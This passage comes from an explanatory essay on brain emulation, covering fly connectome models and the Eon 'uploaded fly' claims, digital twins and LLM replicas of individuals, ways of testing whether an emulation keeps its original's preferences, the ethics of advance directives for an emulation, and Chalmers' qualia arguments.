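where $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$, and $s_j$ is $+1$ if $j$ excites other neurons and $-1$ if it inhibits them. Software had predicted the signs from the appearance of the synapses.

The modellers fitted only $W$, a single number shared by all 50 million synapses. They chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second drove a motor neuron called MN9, which helps extend the fly's mouthparts, to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

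The researchers then stimulated other taste neurons in the model, noted which cells responded, and tested the results in real flies by recording the cells' activity or by switching cells on or off to see whether feeding changed. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91% were correct. It correctly predicted that the pathways for sugar and water partly overlap, and that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. It also identified the small circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae.

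This is impressive for a model with one fitted number, but the tests covered only a few circuits. The model leaves out gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between neurons, and treats dopamine and serotonin as simple excitation. Its neurons also never fire unless something stimulates them. A model of Ada with the same design would have no brain activity in a dark, quiet room, where the real Ada might be planning her week.

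The model is a borderline case by Zanichelli and colleagues' standard. It includes about 127,400 of the fly brain's 139,255 neurons, or 91%, which meets the report's original threshold but not the website's. It also arguably falls short on cell types, since its neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons.

Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly's visual system uses training to fill in some of what the wiring data leave out. They took detailed wiring from a small part of the eye's circuitry and repeated it across 721 columns, giving about 45,000 neurons of 64 types. This wiring determined which cells connected and by how many synapses. The strength of a single synapse between each pair of types was unknown, as were each type's resting voltage and speed of response. The team adjusted these values until the network could estimate the direction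 and speed of movement in clips from an animated film.

The model's cells came to respond as real ones do, although the model was never trained to imitate recordings of neurons. Some cells responded to light and others to dark, and the cells known to detect motion became sensitive to particular directions. Much of this disappeared when the team scrambled the wiring or the signs of the synapses, so the wiring contributed something that training alone did not.

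The method depends on knowing what a circuit is for. Detecting motion is a clear task, but no one could write down a comparable task for the circuits behind Ada's affection for her sister. The model also describes a typical fly's visual system, because every column is a copy of the same template and all cells of a type share their fitted values.

### Eon's fly

Eon Systems combined these two models with a virtual body. In its video, a fly crosses a sandpit towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust from its antennae, walks on and eats. According to Eon Systems, the program repeats four steps:

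1. **Sensing.** Events in the virtual world activate matching neurons in the brain model. Sugar under a leg activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. **Brain.** Shiu and colleagues' model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. **Commands.** Software reads the activity of a few neurons that carry signals out of the brain. One called oDN1 sets the forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 control turning, and MN9 triggers feeding.
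4. **Movement.** Ready-made controllers turn these commands into movements of the legs and mouthparts. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

The body is NeuroMechFly v2, developed at EPFL, a Swiss university. *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate* describes its realistic joints, virtual eyes and antennae that detect smells. Eon slightly modified the body's existing walking controllers, which imitate recordings of real flies. The brain model determines when the fly walks and which way it turns, while the controllers coordinate its six legs. In a living fly, thousands of neurons in the nerve cord coordinate the legs, and Eon's model includes none of them.

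Eon's engineers also chose by hand how strongly each command affects the body. The visual model produces much of the flickering activity in the video, but they call its contribution "decorative" because it hardly affects what the simulated fly does. A real fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands from the brain and work in groups, so the handful Eon uses is a very simplified set of controls.

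Eon compares these neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let us predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. Controlling a body through these neurons is a reasonable way to build a demonstration but a poor way to test a brain, because the body responds to the same signals in the same way whatever produces them.

The headline that millions of people saw included none of this caution. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". Andregg attributes this success to the connections, the number of synapses in each, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the simple neuron model, but admits that the fly can't form long-term memories and that nobody scanned the original fly's body.

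The 91% figure almost certainly comes from earlier tests of the brain model without a body. Andregg's post describes no test of the virtual fly against real flies. Eon's first announcement, quoted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, put the bodiless model's accuracy at 95%. Either number would describe the accuracy of a set of predictions about particular circuits, not how often the virtual fly behaves like a real one. Eon's Philip Shiu, who led the work on the brain model, also co-wrote Zanichelli and colleagues' report, and the report's website discloses that he owns shares in Eon.

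### Can a fly be partly uploaded?

Andregg defended the announcement by telling The Verge, "I don't think of uploading as a binary concept", and describing different levels of upload. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* (2026), an essay on the blog Preserving Hope, replies that this would make every model that uses anatomical wiring a partial upload, including Shiu and colleagues' model before Eon worked with it. The essay argues that nobody who had made a rough sketch based on a photograph would say they had partially uploaded the photograph.

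Andregg is right that success can come in degrees, as it does on Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder. Someone can upload a photograph as a blurry thumbnail, but the thumbnail still copies one particular photograph, whereas Eon's fly behaves like flies in general. The fly falls short of level 4 on the ladder because it has only a handful of behaviours and can't learn. There is also no evidence that it reaches level 5, since Eon didn't compare it with the individual fly that supplied the connectome.

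The critics include the Carboncopies Foundation, which works towards brain emulation. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body with built-in balance and a fixed gait will turn almost any signal into a step, which hides mistakes in the brain model. The virtual world may also have been so simple that the fly had only one sensible thing to do at each moment. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* suggests that a short script could have replaced the connectome by making the fly groom if there was dust, feed if there was sugar, and otherwise walk.

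The foundation would look inside the model instead. A real fly has a ring of neurons that works as a compass, in which a patch of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. If an emulation's compass behaved the same way, that would be evidence about its brain that a ready-made walking controller could not supply.

### A worm that walks like a fly

The "digital sphinx", Brunton's combination of a worm's nervous system and a fly's body, tests the critics' suspicion. An artificial network translates the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's leg muscles, and training adjusts this translation until the body walks. A worm has no legs, so its wiring can't contain instructions for walking, and the skill must come from the training.

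The Transmitter reports that Srinivas Turaga, who studies connectome models at the Janelia research campus, thinks any random network connected to the body in this way might also produce a walking fly. Cowley's explanation is that even 300 neurons produce enough varied activity for a learning program to find patterns that move the legs.

The sphinx differs from Eon's method in how it links the nervous system to the body. Brunton's team trained the link, while Eon describes setting its links by hand and attaching them to controllers that could already produce walking. The difference doesn't help Eon much, because in both cases the ability to walk lies outside the connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that has no connectome, yet walks, flies and steers by sight under the control of an artificial network trained on real flies' movements.

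A simple calculation shows why lifelike walking is weak evidence that a brain model is faithful. Suppose we give a model a 10% chance of being faithful, then see it walk in a body that would walk with 99% of faithful models and 90% of unfaithful ones. The odds of faithfulness rise by a factor of only $0.99/0.90 = 1.1$, which raises the probability from 10% to about 11%. If only 5% of unfaithful models could make the body walk, the same result would raise the probability to 69%.

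By this reasoning, the best evidence for Eon's brain model comes from Shiu and colleagues' predictions, which are two years older than the video. Most of them were correct, though they could easily have been wrong. A randomly wired network would be very unlikely to identify which of more than 100,000 neurons respond to sugar, or which ones a fly needs in order to feed.

### The male fly

The male fly's connectome covers about 166,000 neurons, including some 33,000 in the nerve cord. A modeller could therefore try to compute the leg movements from the fly's own wiring, which removes one of Eon's excuses for not doing so. The connectome set off a craze in September 2026. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) describes videos of virtual flies playing the video games Beat Saber and Doom, controlling a robot and trading cryptocurrency.

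Mineault, a neuroscientist, looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most did not show a complete path from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said that it had learned a single song and made little use of what it saw. Others had added a flexible learning program on top of the connectome, or changed the connectome's values through training. We can then learn little about the fly's wiring from a good score, for the same reason that we can learn little about the worm's wiring from the sphinx's walk. Getting an unaltered connectome to sense and act is still a research problem.

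Mineault also points to a difference that makes it risky to generalise from fly models to mammals. Flies' brains are very similar to one another, and their wiring determines much of what they do, whereas learning plays a much larger part in the mammalian cortex. A model that counts synapses and treats them all as equally strong may therefore work well for a fly's feeding reflex but badly for anything Ada has learned.

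### Bigger brains and digital twins

Some existing models have about as many neurons as a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a "Digital Twin Brain" with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time on about 14,000 graphics processors. Its wiring came from brain scans that divide the brain into 3-millimetre cubes, each holding nearly two million neurons on average. The scans give rough probabilities of connection between cubes, and the program fills in the individual synapses at random. After fitting, its simulated scanner signal correlated at 0.75 with a real person's across the cortex. A model can therefore have as many neurons as Ada and reproduce a fair amount of her brain scan without copying any of her synapses.

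The international team's nearly 7,000 "digital twin brains" are also fitted to individuals, but they are far coarser.

The most detailed digital twins so far are of mice. A team led by Eric Wang (2025) collected 900 minutes of data from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films, and trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's activity. The network has a core that all the mice share and parts that the team refits for each animal. It predicts responses to films the mouse has never seen, and its artificial neurons came to respond most to particular angles and positions, much as real neurons do. By the definitions in Zanichelli and colleagues' report, this is still a simulation, because the network's connections don't correspond to the mouse's.

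Models built from real wiring therefore tell us little about individuals, and models fitted to an individual don't include that individual's wiring. A few projects have begun to collect both wiring and activity data from the same animal. The MICrONS consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex for nearly 20 hours, then scanned a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. Another team recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva for two hours and has been mapping that fish's connectome. These are the most promising data for emulating a particular animal, though two hours of recording would reveal only a little of what a fish can do.

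### Which of Ada's emulations do they resemble?

Current fly models combine the faults of emulations B and C. Like B, they have nearly complete wiring but no plasticity once running, and like C, they lack the original's synaptic strengths. Shiu and colleagues' model keeps slightly more information about those strengths than C does, because it takes the number of synapses between two neurons from one real fly, and that number roughly indicates the connection's strength. Lappalainen and colleagues' model is closer to C, since it uses the same set of values for every cell of a type. Both models also have some of A's fault, because their connectomes miss some synapses and include false ones.

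The human-sized models are worse than C, which at least has Ada's wiring. No model yet resembles D, an emulation with a person's memories but altered values, because none contains a memory that anyone has traced to the original animal.

Flies could provide a modest test of whether an emulation preserves anything specific to an individual. Even genetically identical flies differ in their behavior. Some tend to turn left and others right, for example, and the preference persists for days. A team could measure one fly's preference, scan its brain, and see whether the resulting model turned the same way more often than a model of another fly. An emulation with C's fault should still pass if the preference depends on wiring, but if it depends on synaptic strengths, only a model built from measurements of those strengths would pass.

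## Whether an emulation keeps the original's preferences, and whose wishes count

A person's preferences are harder to check than a fly's tendency to turn left or right, because a person has thousands of them, changes her mind about some, and may never have faced the choices that matter most. Emulation D remembers everything about Ada's sister and the house, so it could answer questions about Ada's life for a long time before anyone noticed that it wanted different things than she did. If the laboratory did notice, someone would have to decide whether to follow Ada's wishes or D's.

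### Testing an emulation

Linssen and Koene would test both an emulation's network activity and its behaviour. To test network activity, a laboratory would compare how often neurons fire, how the gaps between their spikes vary, how closely they fire together, and how the whole network responds to a stimulus.

It would test behaviour with standard psychological tests. The N-back task tests working memory by showing a person a series of letters and having her respond whenever the current letter matches the one, say, three steps earlier. The Stroop test measures how well she can override a habit by having her name the ink colour when, for example, the word "red" is printed in green. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures how flexibly she changes strategy when the feedback changes. Linssen and Koene would add tests of social behaviour, professional skill, and specific personal memories. They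 also expect laboratories to use personality tests.

Neither behavioral tests nor tests of network activity are enough alone. A system with different workings can behave convincingly, as the worm's nervous system did when it made a fly's body walk. Tests of network activity measure the workings, but Linssen and Koene point out that nobody can yet decode spikes in general, so a difference in firing might mean that Ada no longer loves her sister or might mean nothing.

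The laboratory can't test Ada after a destructive scan, so it must test her beforehand. It should do so at least twice, because her own scores will vary from day to day.

Linssen and Koene describe even a comprehensive battery of tests as "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity. Researchers have not agreed on which tests to include or what scores would be good enough. Uploading may also change what a person wants, which better tests wouldn't solve. Linssen and Koene think a person's personality, needs, desires and goals could all shift once she leaves her biological body. Someone who no longer eats or ages might well care less about her pension and more about who owns the computer she runs on. A perfect emulation of Ada could therefore differ from her on a test of preferences, for reasons that would have changed Ada's preferences too.

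They suggest giving the first battery right after the upload, before the person has had much time to adjust. This helps, but some errors take time to appear. If the emulation's plasticity is slightly wrong, it might match Ada on the first day and drift away from her over a year. By then, the laboratory could no longer easily separate the error from ordinary adjustment.

If the error was numerical, a second emulation from the same scan with finer settings could help reveal it. Both emulations would go through the same upheaval, so if their preferences differed by more than chance would explain, the settings would be the likely cause.

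### A score for preferences

A simple preference score compares an emulation's answers with the original's, and allows for the fact that people don't always agree with themselves. Let $A$ be the share of questions on which the emulation gives the answer Ada gave, and let $R$ be the share on which Ada gives the same answer when someone asks her again a few weeks later. The score is

$$S = \frac{A}{R}.$$

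If the emulation matches 68% of Ada's answers and Ada repeats 80% of them, the score is $68/80 = 85\%$. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes the same adjustment in research on artificial survey respondents, where a score of 1.0 means a model predicts a person as well as her own earlier answers do. The adjustment is reasonable, but it makes the result sound better than it is, because this emulation still disagrees with Ada's first answers on nearly a third of the questions.

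An emulation can score above 100%. Suppose Ada gives her usual answer to each yes-or-no question 90% of the time. If she answers the questions twice, her answers will agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of them. An emulation that always gives her usual answer will match her 90% of the time and score $0.90/0.82 \approx 110\%$, although it lacks her occasional changes of mind.

*Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) proposes that an emulation should match the whole range of responses a person might give and how likely each one is, a target that would expose this fault. The best copy would then be one that "diverges from the original as the original would have diverged from itself". This is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's idea that an emulation's error need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. Whether an emulation meets this target is hard to test, because nobody can put Ada in exactly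 the same situation a hundred times.

A high average can also hide errors in rare, grave choices. Suppose Ada takes a test of 1,000 questions, ten of which are about grave matters such as whether to end her mother's life support. When she retakes it, she repeats all ten of her grave answers and 790 of the other 990, for a total of 800. An emulation that matches 680 of her ordinary answers and none of the grave ones scores $680/800 = 85\%$ relative to Ada's own consistency. If it also matched all ten grave answers, it would score 86%.

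The test could give grave choices more weight. If each counted as much as 100 ordinary ones, the first emulation would score 38% and the second 94%. Ada seems the best person to choose the weights before the scan. But ten questions are too few to measure accuracy on grave choices well. Even an emulation that got all ten right could have an error rate as high as 26% on such choices, at the usual 95% confidence level. Adding more questions would help only if Ada's answers to imaginary dilemmas predicted what she would really do.

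Families already make grave choices for patients who can't speak for themselves, and they often misjudge what the patient would want. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that even close relatives rarely represent a patient's wishes with more than 68% accuracy. An emulation that matched 68% of Ada's grave choices would do about as well as her family. That may be good enough for an adviser, but people who believed the emulation was Ada would be much less likely to question its decisions.

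### Copies made from behaviour alone

Researchers have already built simulations of thousands of people without scanning their brains. They give a language model a record of what someone has said about herself, then ask it to answer new questions as she would. These simulations show how much of a person's preferences one can predict from such a record.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built replicas of 1,052 American adults, each of whom had spoken to an AI interviewer for about two hours. The first version became known for the replicas' 85% score on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, after adjustment for how consistently participants repeated their own answers. A 2026 revision used a newer model and reports the raw figures, including that participants repeated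 79.5% of their own answers after two weeks.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Retest-adjusted score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic facts, such as age and politics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview and surveys, with training on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |

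The last column shows how far each method gets from the accuracy of guessing the most common answer towards the participants' own consistency. This is more informative than the retest-adjusted score, because someone who knows nothing about Ada can get a retest-adjusted score of 75% by assuming that she agrees with the majority. A two-hour interview gets the replica halfway from that baseline to Ada's own consistency.

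The replicas did worse at predicting choices in five economic games that participants played for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, replicas built from interviews and surveys missed a participant's choice by 0.29 on average. Replicas with only demographic facts missed by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. When participants repeated the games, their own choices differed by 0.21. The interviews and surveys therefore didn't improve the predictions. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when incentives change. Selling a house also has real stakes, so a conversation with D about generosity might not reveal what D would do.

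In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans roughly 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences, and later repeated 88 of them. The agreement between people's first and second answers was 81.7%. "Digital twins" built from the rest of the data had 71.7% agreement with people's answers, which is about 88% of the agreement people had with themselves.

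This result looks much less impressive in a follow-up, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, in which Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from sharing news articles to applying for jobs. They measured accuracy as one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. Twins given all the data scored 0.748, twins given only demographic facts scored 0.746, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between twins and people, which measures whether a twin gives a high answer when its person does, averaged only 0.20.

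Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a twin can be fairly accurate without being much like anyone in particular. They split person $p$'s answer to question $i$ into the average answer $\mu_i$ and the person's deviation from it:

$$y_{pi} = \mu_i + d_{pi}.$$

A model can do well by predicting $\mu_i$ for everybody. In four datasets, that method beat the language models by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The models' predictions accounted for only 2% to 11% of the variation in people's deviations.

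Some of that variation is unpredictable noise. Ahn and colleagues estimate from the repeated questions in Toubia and colleagues' data that 61% of the variation is stable. Only a tenth of the stable part reflects general habits, such as giving high ratings to everything. The rest is specific to particular questions. For example, Ada likes most kinds of travel but can't stand boats. The twins recovered about a tenth of this specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Ada's wish to leave her house to her sister is this kind of specific preference.

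Digital twins can match a group's averages even when they misrepresent the individuals in it. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that shuffling twins' answers among the people they stood for would leave the group's averages unchanged. They found that twins could reproduce average effects in experiments while giving little information about which people differed from the average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports much the same for personality questionnaires, with GPT-4 as a limited exception.

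These results seem to conflict with Park and colleagues', whose best replicas captured something specific to each person. They agreed with the real person 73% of the time, but only 64% of the time with a replica that had no information about her. The subject of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Ahn and colleagues found that twins recovered far more of people's specific preferences on ten questions about government policies than on 29 questions on other subjects. The General Social Survey is largely about attitudes, and Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. A replica does best when its person has already talked about something closely related to the question.

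### The diary and the unfamiliar choice

The model trained on a diary, which Zanichelli and colleagues use to explain simulation, has the same problem. It has learned the patterns in the text but not what caused the diarist to write it, so it is likely to fail in a new situation.

Suppose Ada's diary covers thirty quiet years in which she often did her sister small favours. She could have written the same diary whether or not she would mortgage her house to rescue her sister. The model has to predict whether she would, and its prediction will probably reflect what people like her usually do. Ada may not know either, but her brain would produce a decision if her sister needed rescuing.

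The best reason to prefer an emulation to a replica built from behaviour is that an emulation is meant to reproduce the mechanisms behind Ada's choices. If the same mechanisms produce her familiar choices and her unfamiliar ones, an emulation that reproduces them accurately can get both right. But a model fitted only to calm days may have the mechanisms wrong, so a good test of preferences should include situations unlike any that the modeller used to build the emulation.

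An emulation's values would matter most if it held power. Some people concerned about AI safety have proposed emulating trusted individuals and running many copies of them to make or check decisions while companies develop very advanced AI. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a related hope, that AI with a brain-like architecture might be easier to align with human values. Using emulations this way would require a trustworthy person's values to survive emulation, and D is an example of how they might not. Small chemical differences can affect how people think. For example, Linssen and Koene cite a common variant of a gene involved in breaking down dopamine, and researchers have associated this variant with better working memory. If a model got such chemistry wrong, all its copies would have the same fault, so a vote among them wouldn't correct it. The decisions would also be rare, grave and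 unfamiliar, which makes them the hardest to test in advance. Nobody has emulated even a mouse, so trustworthy human emulations would probably arrive too late to help.

### Ada's instructions and D's refusal

Suppose Ada left written instructions before her scan. They give her house to her sister and require the laboratory to restore the emulation's values from the scan if tests show that they have changed. D, the emulation, understands the instructions and rejects them. It wants to sell the house, and it doesn't want anyone to alter its mind.

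Families and doctors face similar conflicts over dementia. A woman who prizes her independence may write that she doesn't want treatment to prolong her life if she develops dementia. Years later she has forgotten why she minded, and enjoys music and her garden. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known argument for following her earlier wishes.

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) argues that we should respect people's decisions, even those we think are bad for them, because autonomy lets each of us shape a life around our own character and convictions. People's knowledge of their own interests can't be the only reason, since we let people smoke even when they agree that they would be better off stopping. Deciding how one's life should end is part of shaping it. So a competent person's instructions should bind those who care for her later, even if she then asks for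 something else, provided she didn't change her mind while she was still competent. Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy.

Dworkin supports it with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If he later asks for a transfusion simply because he finds that he wants to live, Dworkin thinks doctors should give it to him. But if he asks while deranged by an accident, Dworkin thinks giving it would violate his autonomy, because he no longer has the capacity to overrule his earlier decision.

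This argument supports D's wishes more than Ada's. D is not confused, its choices are stable, and it can explain them. If D is Ada, its refusal counts as Ada changing her mind while competent. If D isn't Ada, Ada's instructions are one person's orders about how to treat another. Dworkin admits that if identity doesn't survive dementia, he would have to abandon many of his conclusions.

A defender of Ada's instructions could cite Dworkin's qualification that a patient may have lost the relevant capacity if his choices contradict one another or reflect no coherent character, or "perhaps" if they break radically with his earlier values. D's values may well be a radical break. But if that were enough to make someone incompetent, nobody could competently undergo a religious conversion.

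The defender might reply that converts have reasons, whereas D changed because of a fault. This difference may matter to whether the new values are authentic. But for Dworkin it is enough that the Witness finds he wants to live, whether or not he has reasons.

### Dresser and Jaworska

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that carers have to decide for the patient as they are now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* summarizes her argument that a decision can affect only the present and the future, so serving interests the patient no longer has is pointless. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) argues that when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives, carers should sometimes disregard instructions to hasten death.

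Dworkin answers that some interests don't depend on what a person feels at the time. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a meal, from critical interests, which are met when the things the person cares about go well. If a sailor loved his wooden boat, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after his death. Ada's wish to provide for her sister is a critical interest, and it doesn't lapse just because D doesn't share it.

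This helps decide who gets the house more than it helps decide whether to alter D's mind. Giving the sister the house would fulfil Ada's wish without changing anyone's character, although D might lose its home. If D isn't Ada and the scan killed her, her will should take effect as usual. If D is Ada, she is still alive and can change her will. So we have to decide, or at least stipulate, whether D is Ada before we can settle who gets the house, but the demand to alter D's mind is weak either way.

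In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) accepts much of Dworkin's framework but argues that people with dementia can still have critical interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient with moderate Alzheimer's disease who still cares about her family, but whose short-term memory is too poor for her to act on her values without help. Dworkin would let her earlier wishes prevail because she can no longer run her life. Jaworska holds that the patient's present values carry authority as long as she can value things at all, and that other people should help her act on them.

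Emulation B fits this debate better than D does because B can't learn. It might love Ada's sister yet be unable to remember talking to her yesterday. If Ada wrote that nobody should run an emulation that couldn't learn, Dworkin would probably side with Ada, but Jaworska could side with B if it valued its conversations with Ada's sister enough to want more of them. Jaworska's view protects D even more clearly, since D can both value things and act on its values.

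Ada's instructions would have more authority over an emulation too damaged to be a person, which C might be. According to the encyclopedia, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock hold that someone whose successor is a different individual and not a person has something like a property right over it, much as people may decide what happens to their corpses. This is hard to accept if the successor is conscious, because it could suffer from what is done to it and a corpse can't.

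### What a scan changes

D also differs from a patient with dementia in that the laboratory may be able to restore Ada's values, because the scan may still contain the information that D lost. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* notes that people occasionally wake from severe dementia with their old attitudes intact, and the laboratory might be able to cause such an awakening in an emulation. But the paper also argues that respecting someone's autonomy means honouring only the desires that she can be said to have now. A scan in storage has no desires, so on this view there is currently no one with Ada's old desires who could overrule D.

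After a successful repair, the emulation would probably be glad that the laboratory had ignored D's protests, but Dworkin's case of the competent Witness shows that later gratitude isn't enough to justify the repair. If this man asks for blood, Dworkin would give it to him even if we were confident that he would be appalled the next day. Repairing D against its will would be more like withholding blood from him because he will thank us later than like withholding it from the deranged Witness, who will recover and be appalled if the doctors have given him blood.

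Making instructions like Ada's binding could also lead to abuse, because the company that ran D could call any unwelcome wish a fault and edit it out. Doctors don't cause dementia or profit from it, but the company might have made the error and might own the computer. An independent tester could reduce the risk, but would have to distinguish faults from the changes that uploading naturally brings. Ada wrote her instructions without knowing what it was like to be an emulation. Even with her values intact, she might have come to agree with D about the house within a month of waking up as one.

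Ada's instructions have the most force before anyone starts the emulation, when it can't yet object. She can forbid the laboratory to run a model that leaves out neuromodulators, for example, or require it to show first that its method preserves preferences in animals. Once D is running, the laboratory can leave D alone and use the scan to build a second emulation that still cares about Ada's sister, an option that no hospital has.

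## The moral standing of an imperfect emulation

The laboratory has a duty to leave D alone only if D has moral status, meaning that D matters morally for its own sake, whoever it is. Whether D may live in Ada's house depends on its inherited standing, meaning the claims and duties it has because it continues Ada.

Like DigiDave, C might have rights of its own but no claim to the original's property. The reverse is also possible. A company that takes over another acquires its property, contracts and debts, though neither company can feel anything. Legislators could likewise let an emulation take over Ada's mortgage even if it had no conscious experience. That would not settle whether switching off the emulation would wrong anyone.

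### What gives a being moral status

Linssen and Koene report that there is no agreement on which mental capacities an emulation would need to have moral status. The main proposals differ in what they require and in whether status comes in degrees.

| Basis of status | Threshold or degrees? | Emulation B, which can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience, the capacity for good or bad experiences | A low threshold, with more at stake for a being that can feel more | Has status if it is conscious |
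| Personhood, meaning reason and a sense of oneself over time | Usually a high threshold | Qualifies, because it can reason and remembers Ada's life as its own |
| Agency, meaning aims of one's own and the ability to act on them | Degrees | Qualifies, but can't pursue an aim it formed yesterday |
| Relationships with others | Degrees | Keeps Ada's old attachments but can't form lasting new ones |

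Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. If they are right, being made of silicon counts against B's moral status only if it prevents B from feeling, thinking or having relationships.

People who base moral status on personhood have a reason to prefer a threshold, because if status rose with intelligence, an emulation with an improved memory would matter more than Ada did. But a threshold high enough to exclude mice also excludes newborn babies, so its defenders need another reason to protect babies. Relationships are also a doubtful basis for moral status, because an emulation that nobody knew could suffer as much as one with a devoted sister.

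Human amnesia is the closest comparison for B. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain, including much of the hippocampus on both sides, to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could hold a conversation but soon forgot it. With practice he got better at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, though each day he thought the task was new. B has no plasticity at all, so it could not improve even at this task.

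Amnesia doesn't make a person matter less, but it changes what others owe them. Researchers studied Molaison for about fifty years, and he couldn't remember agreeing to it. Anyone experimenting on B would have to ask for its consent each time. B's family should also be careful with bad news, because B would grieve for its mother again every time it heard she had died.

### Fading and dancing qualia

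On most of these accounts, B's status depends on whether it is conscious. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) gives the best-known arguments that a machine could be. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) A system's functional organization consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on inputs. Chalmers argues that functional isomorphs, which share this organization in enough detail to determine all their behaviour, have exactly the same kind of experience.

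The fading qualia argument starts by assuming that this is false:

1. Suppose that Robot, a silicon isomorph of a conscious man, feels nothing.
2. Build a series of systems from the man to Robot by replacing his neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. Every system in the series is his isomorph and behaves as he would.
3. Somewhere in the series, consciousness must either vanish suddenly or fade away.
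4. If it vanishes suddenly, replacing one neuron can wipe out a whole field of vivid experience. No known law of nature has a jump like that.
5. If it fades, a system in the middle, called Joe, has only faint experiences. At a basketball game, Joe talks about the bright red uniforms but sees a tepid pink. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a twinge.
6. Joe is conscious and rational, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he feels, which is very hard to believe.
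7. So Robot is probably conscious too.

The series resembles the monthly operations on Dave's brain, but the question here is whether anyone is conscious, not who it is.

John Searle suggested that the patient might notice the change and want to shout that he was going blind, but hear his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could be having this thought. The remaining neurons are doing just what they did before, and someone who doubts that chips can think can't attribute the thought to them.

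The fading argument leaves open whether Robot's experiences are like the man's. The dancing qualia argument addresses this:

1. Suppose that Robot sees blue where the man sees red.
2. Divide the series into ten equal steps. Red and blue are so different that at least one step must change the experience noticeably.
3. For that step, install the silicon circuit beside the neurons it would replace, with a switch between them.
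4. Flip the switch back and forth. The apple on the desk should turn from red to blue and back again.
5. The functional organization is the same either way, so the person doesn't flinch, comment or even think that anything has changed.
6. A rational person who was paying attention could hardly miss such a change. So isomorphs probably have the same experiences.

Chalmers replaces no more than a tenth of the brain at each step because replacing half of it at once might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience of colour to compare with the present one. He also admits that the argument doesn't quite rule out that experience depends on speed, since a circuit that runs much slower than a brain can't take over part of one. He offers both arguments as reasons to find his principle plausible, not as proofs.

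### Damaged brains as a comparison

Both arguments apply only to isomorphs. Chalmers says that if a silicon system doesn't duplicate the original's organization, his principle "does not even come into play". None of Ada's four emulations duplicates her brain's organization, so his arguments don't directly imply that any of them is conscious.

The arguments can still help, because an emulation that doesn't match Ada may match a damaged version of her brain. If A is otherwise perfect, it is the isomorph of a living woman who has Ada's brain without the synapses that A lacks, so A is conscious if she would be. B's counterpart would be a patient whose synapses can no longer change, and Molaison's case gives some reason to expect that she would be awake and aware. The method is much less useful for C, because a living brain with averaged synaptic strengths might have constant seizures or no activity,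 and no patient has ever been in that condition.

Imperfect parts also weaken the fading argument. People lose consciousness gradually when they fall asleep, and Chalmers sees nothing strange in this, because their abilities fade as well. If Ada's replacement parts worked badly, her experience could fade along with her abilities without making her strangely mistaken about it. Or she might be mistaken in the way that some people who have gone blind insist they can see. Chalmers sets such cases aside because these people's reasoning is impaired. A faulty emulation's reasoning might be impaired too, so its report that it was comfortable would be weaker evidence than the same report from Ada if her parts worked well.

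### The biological view

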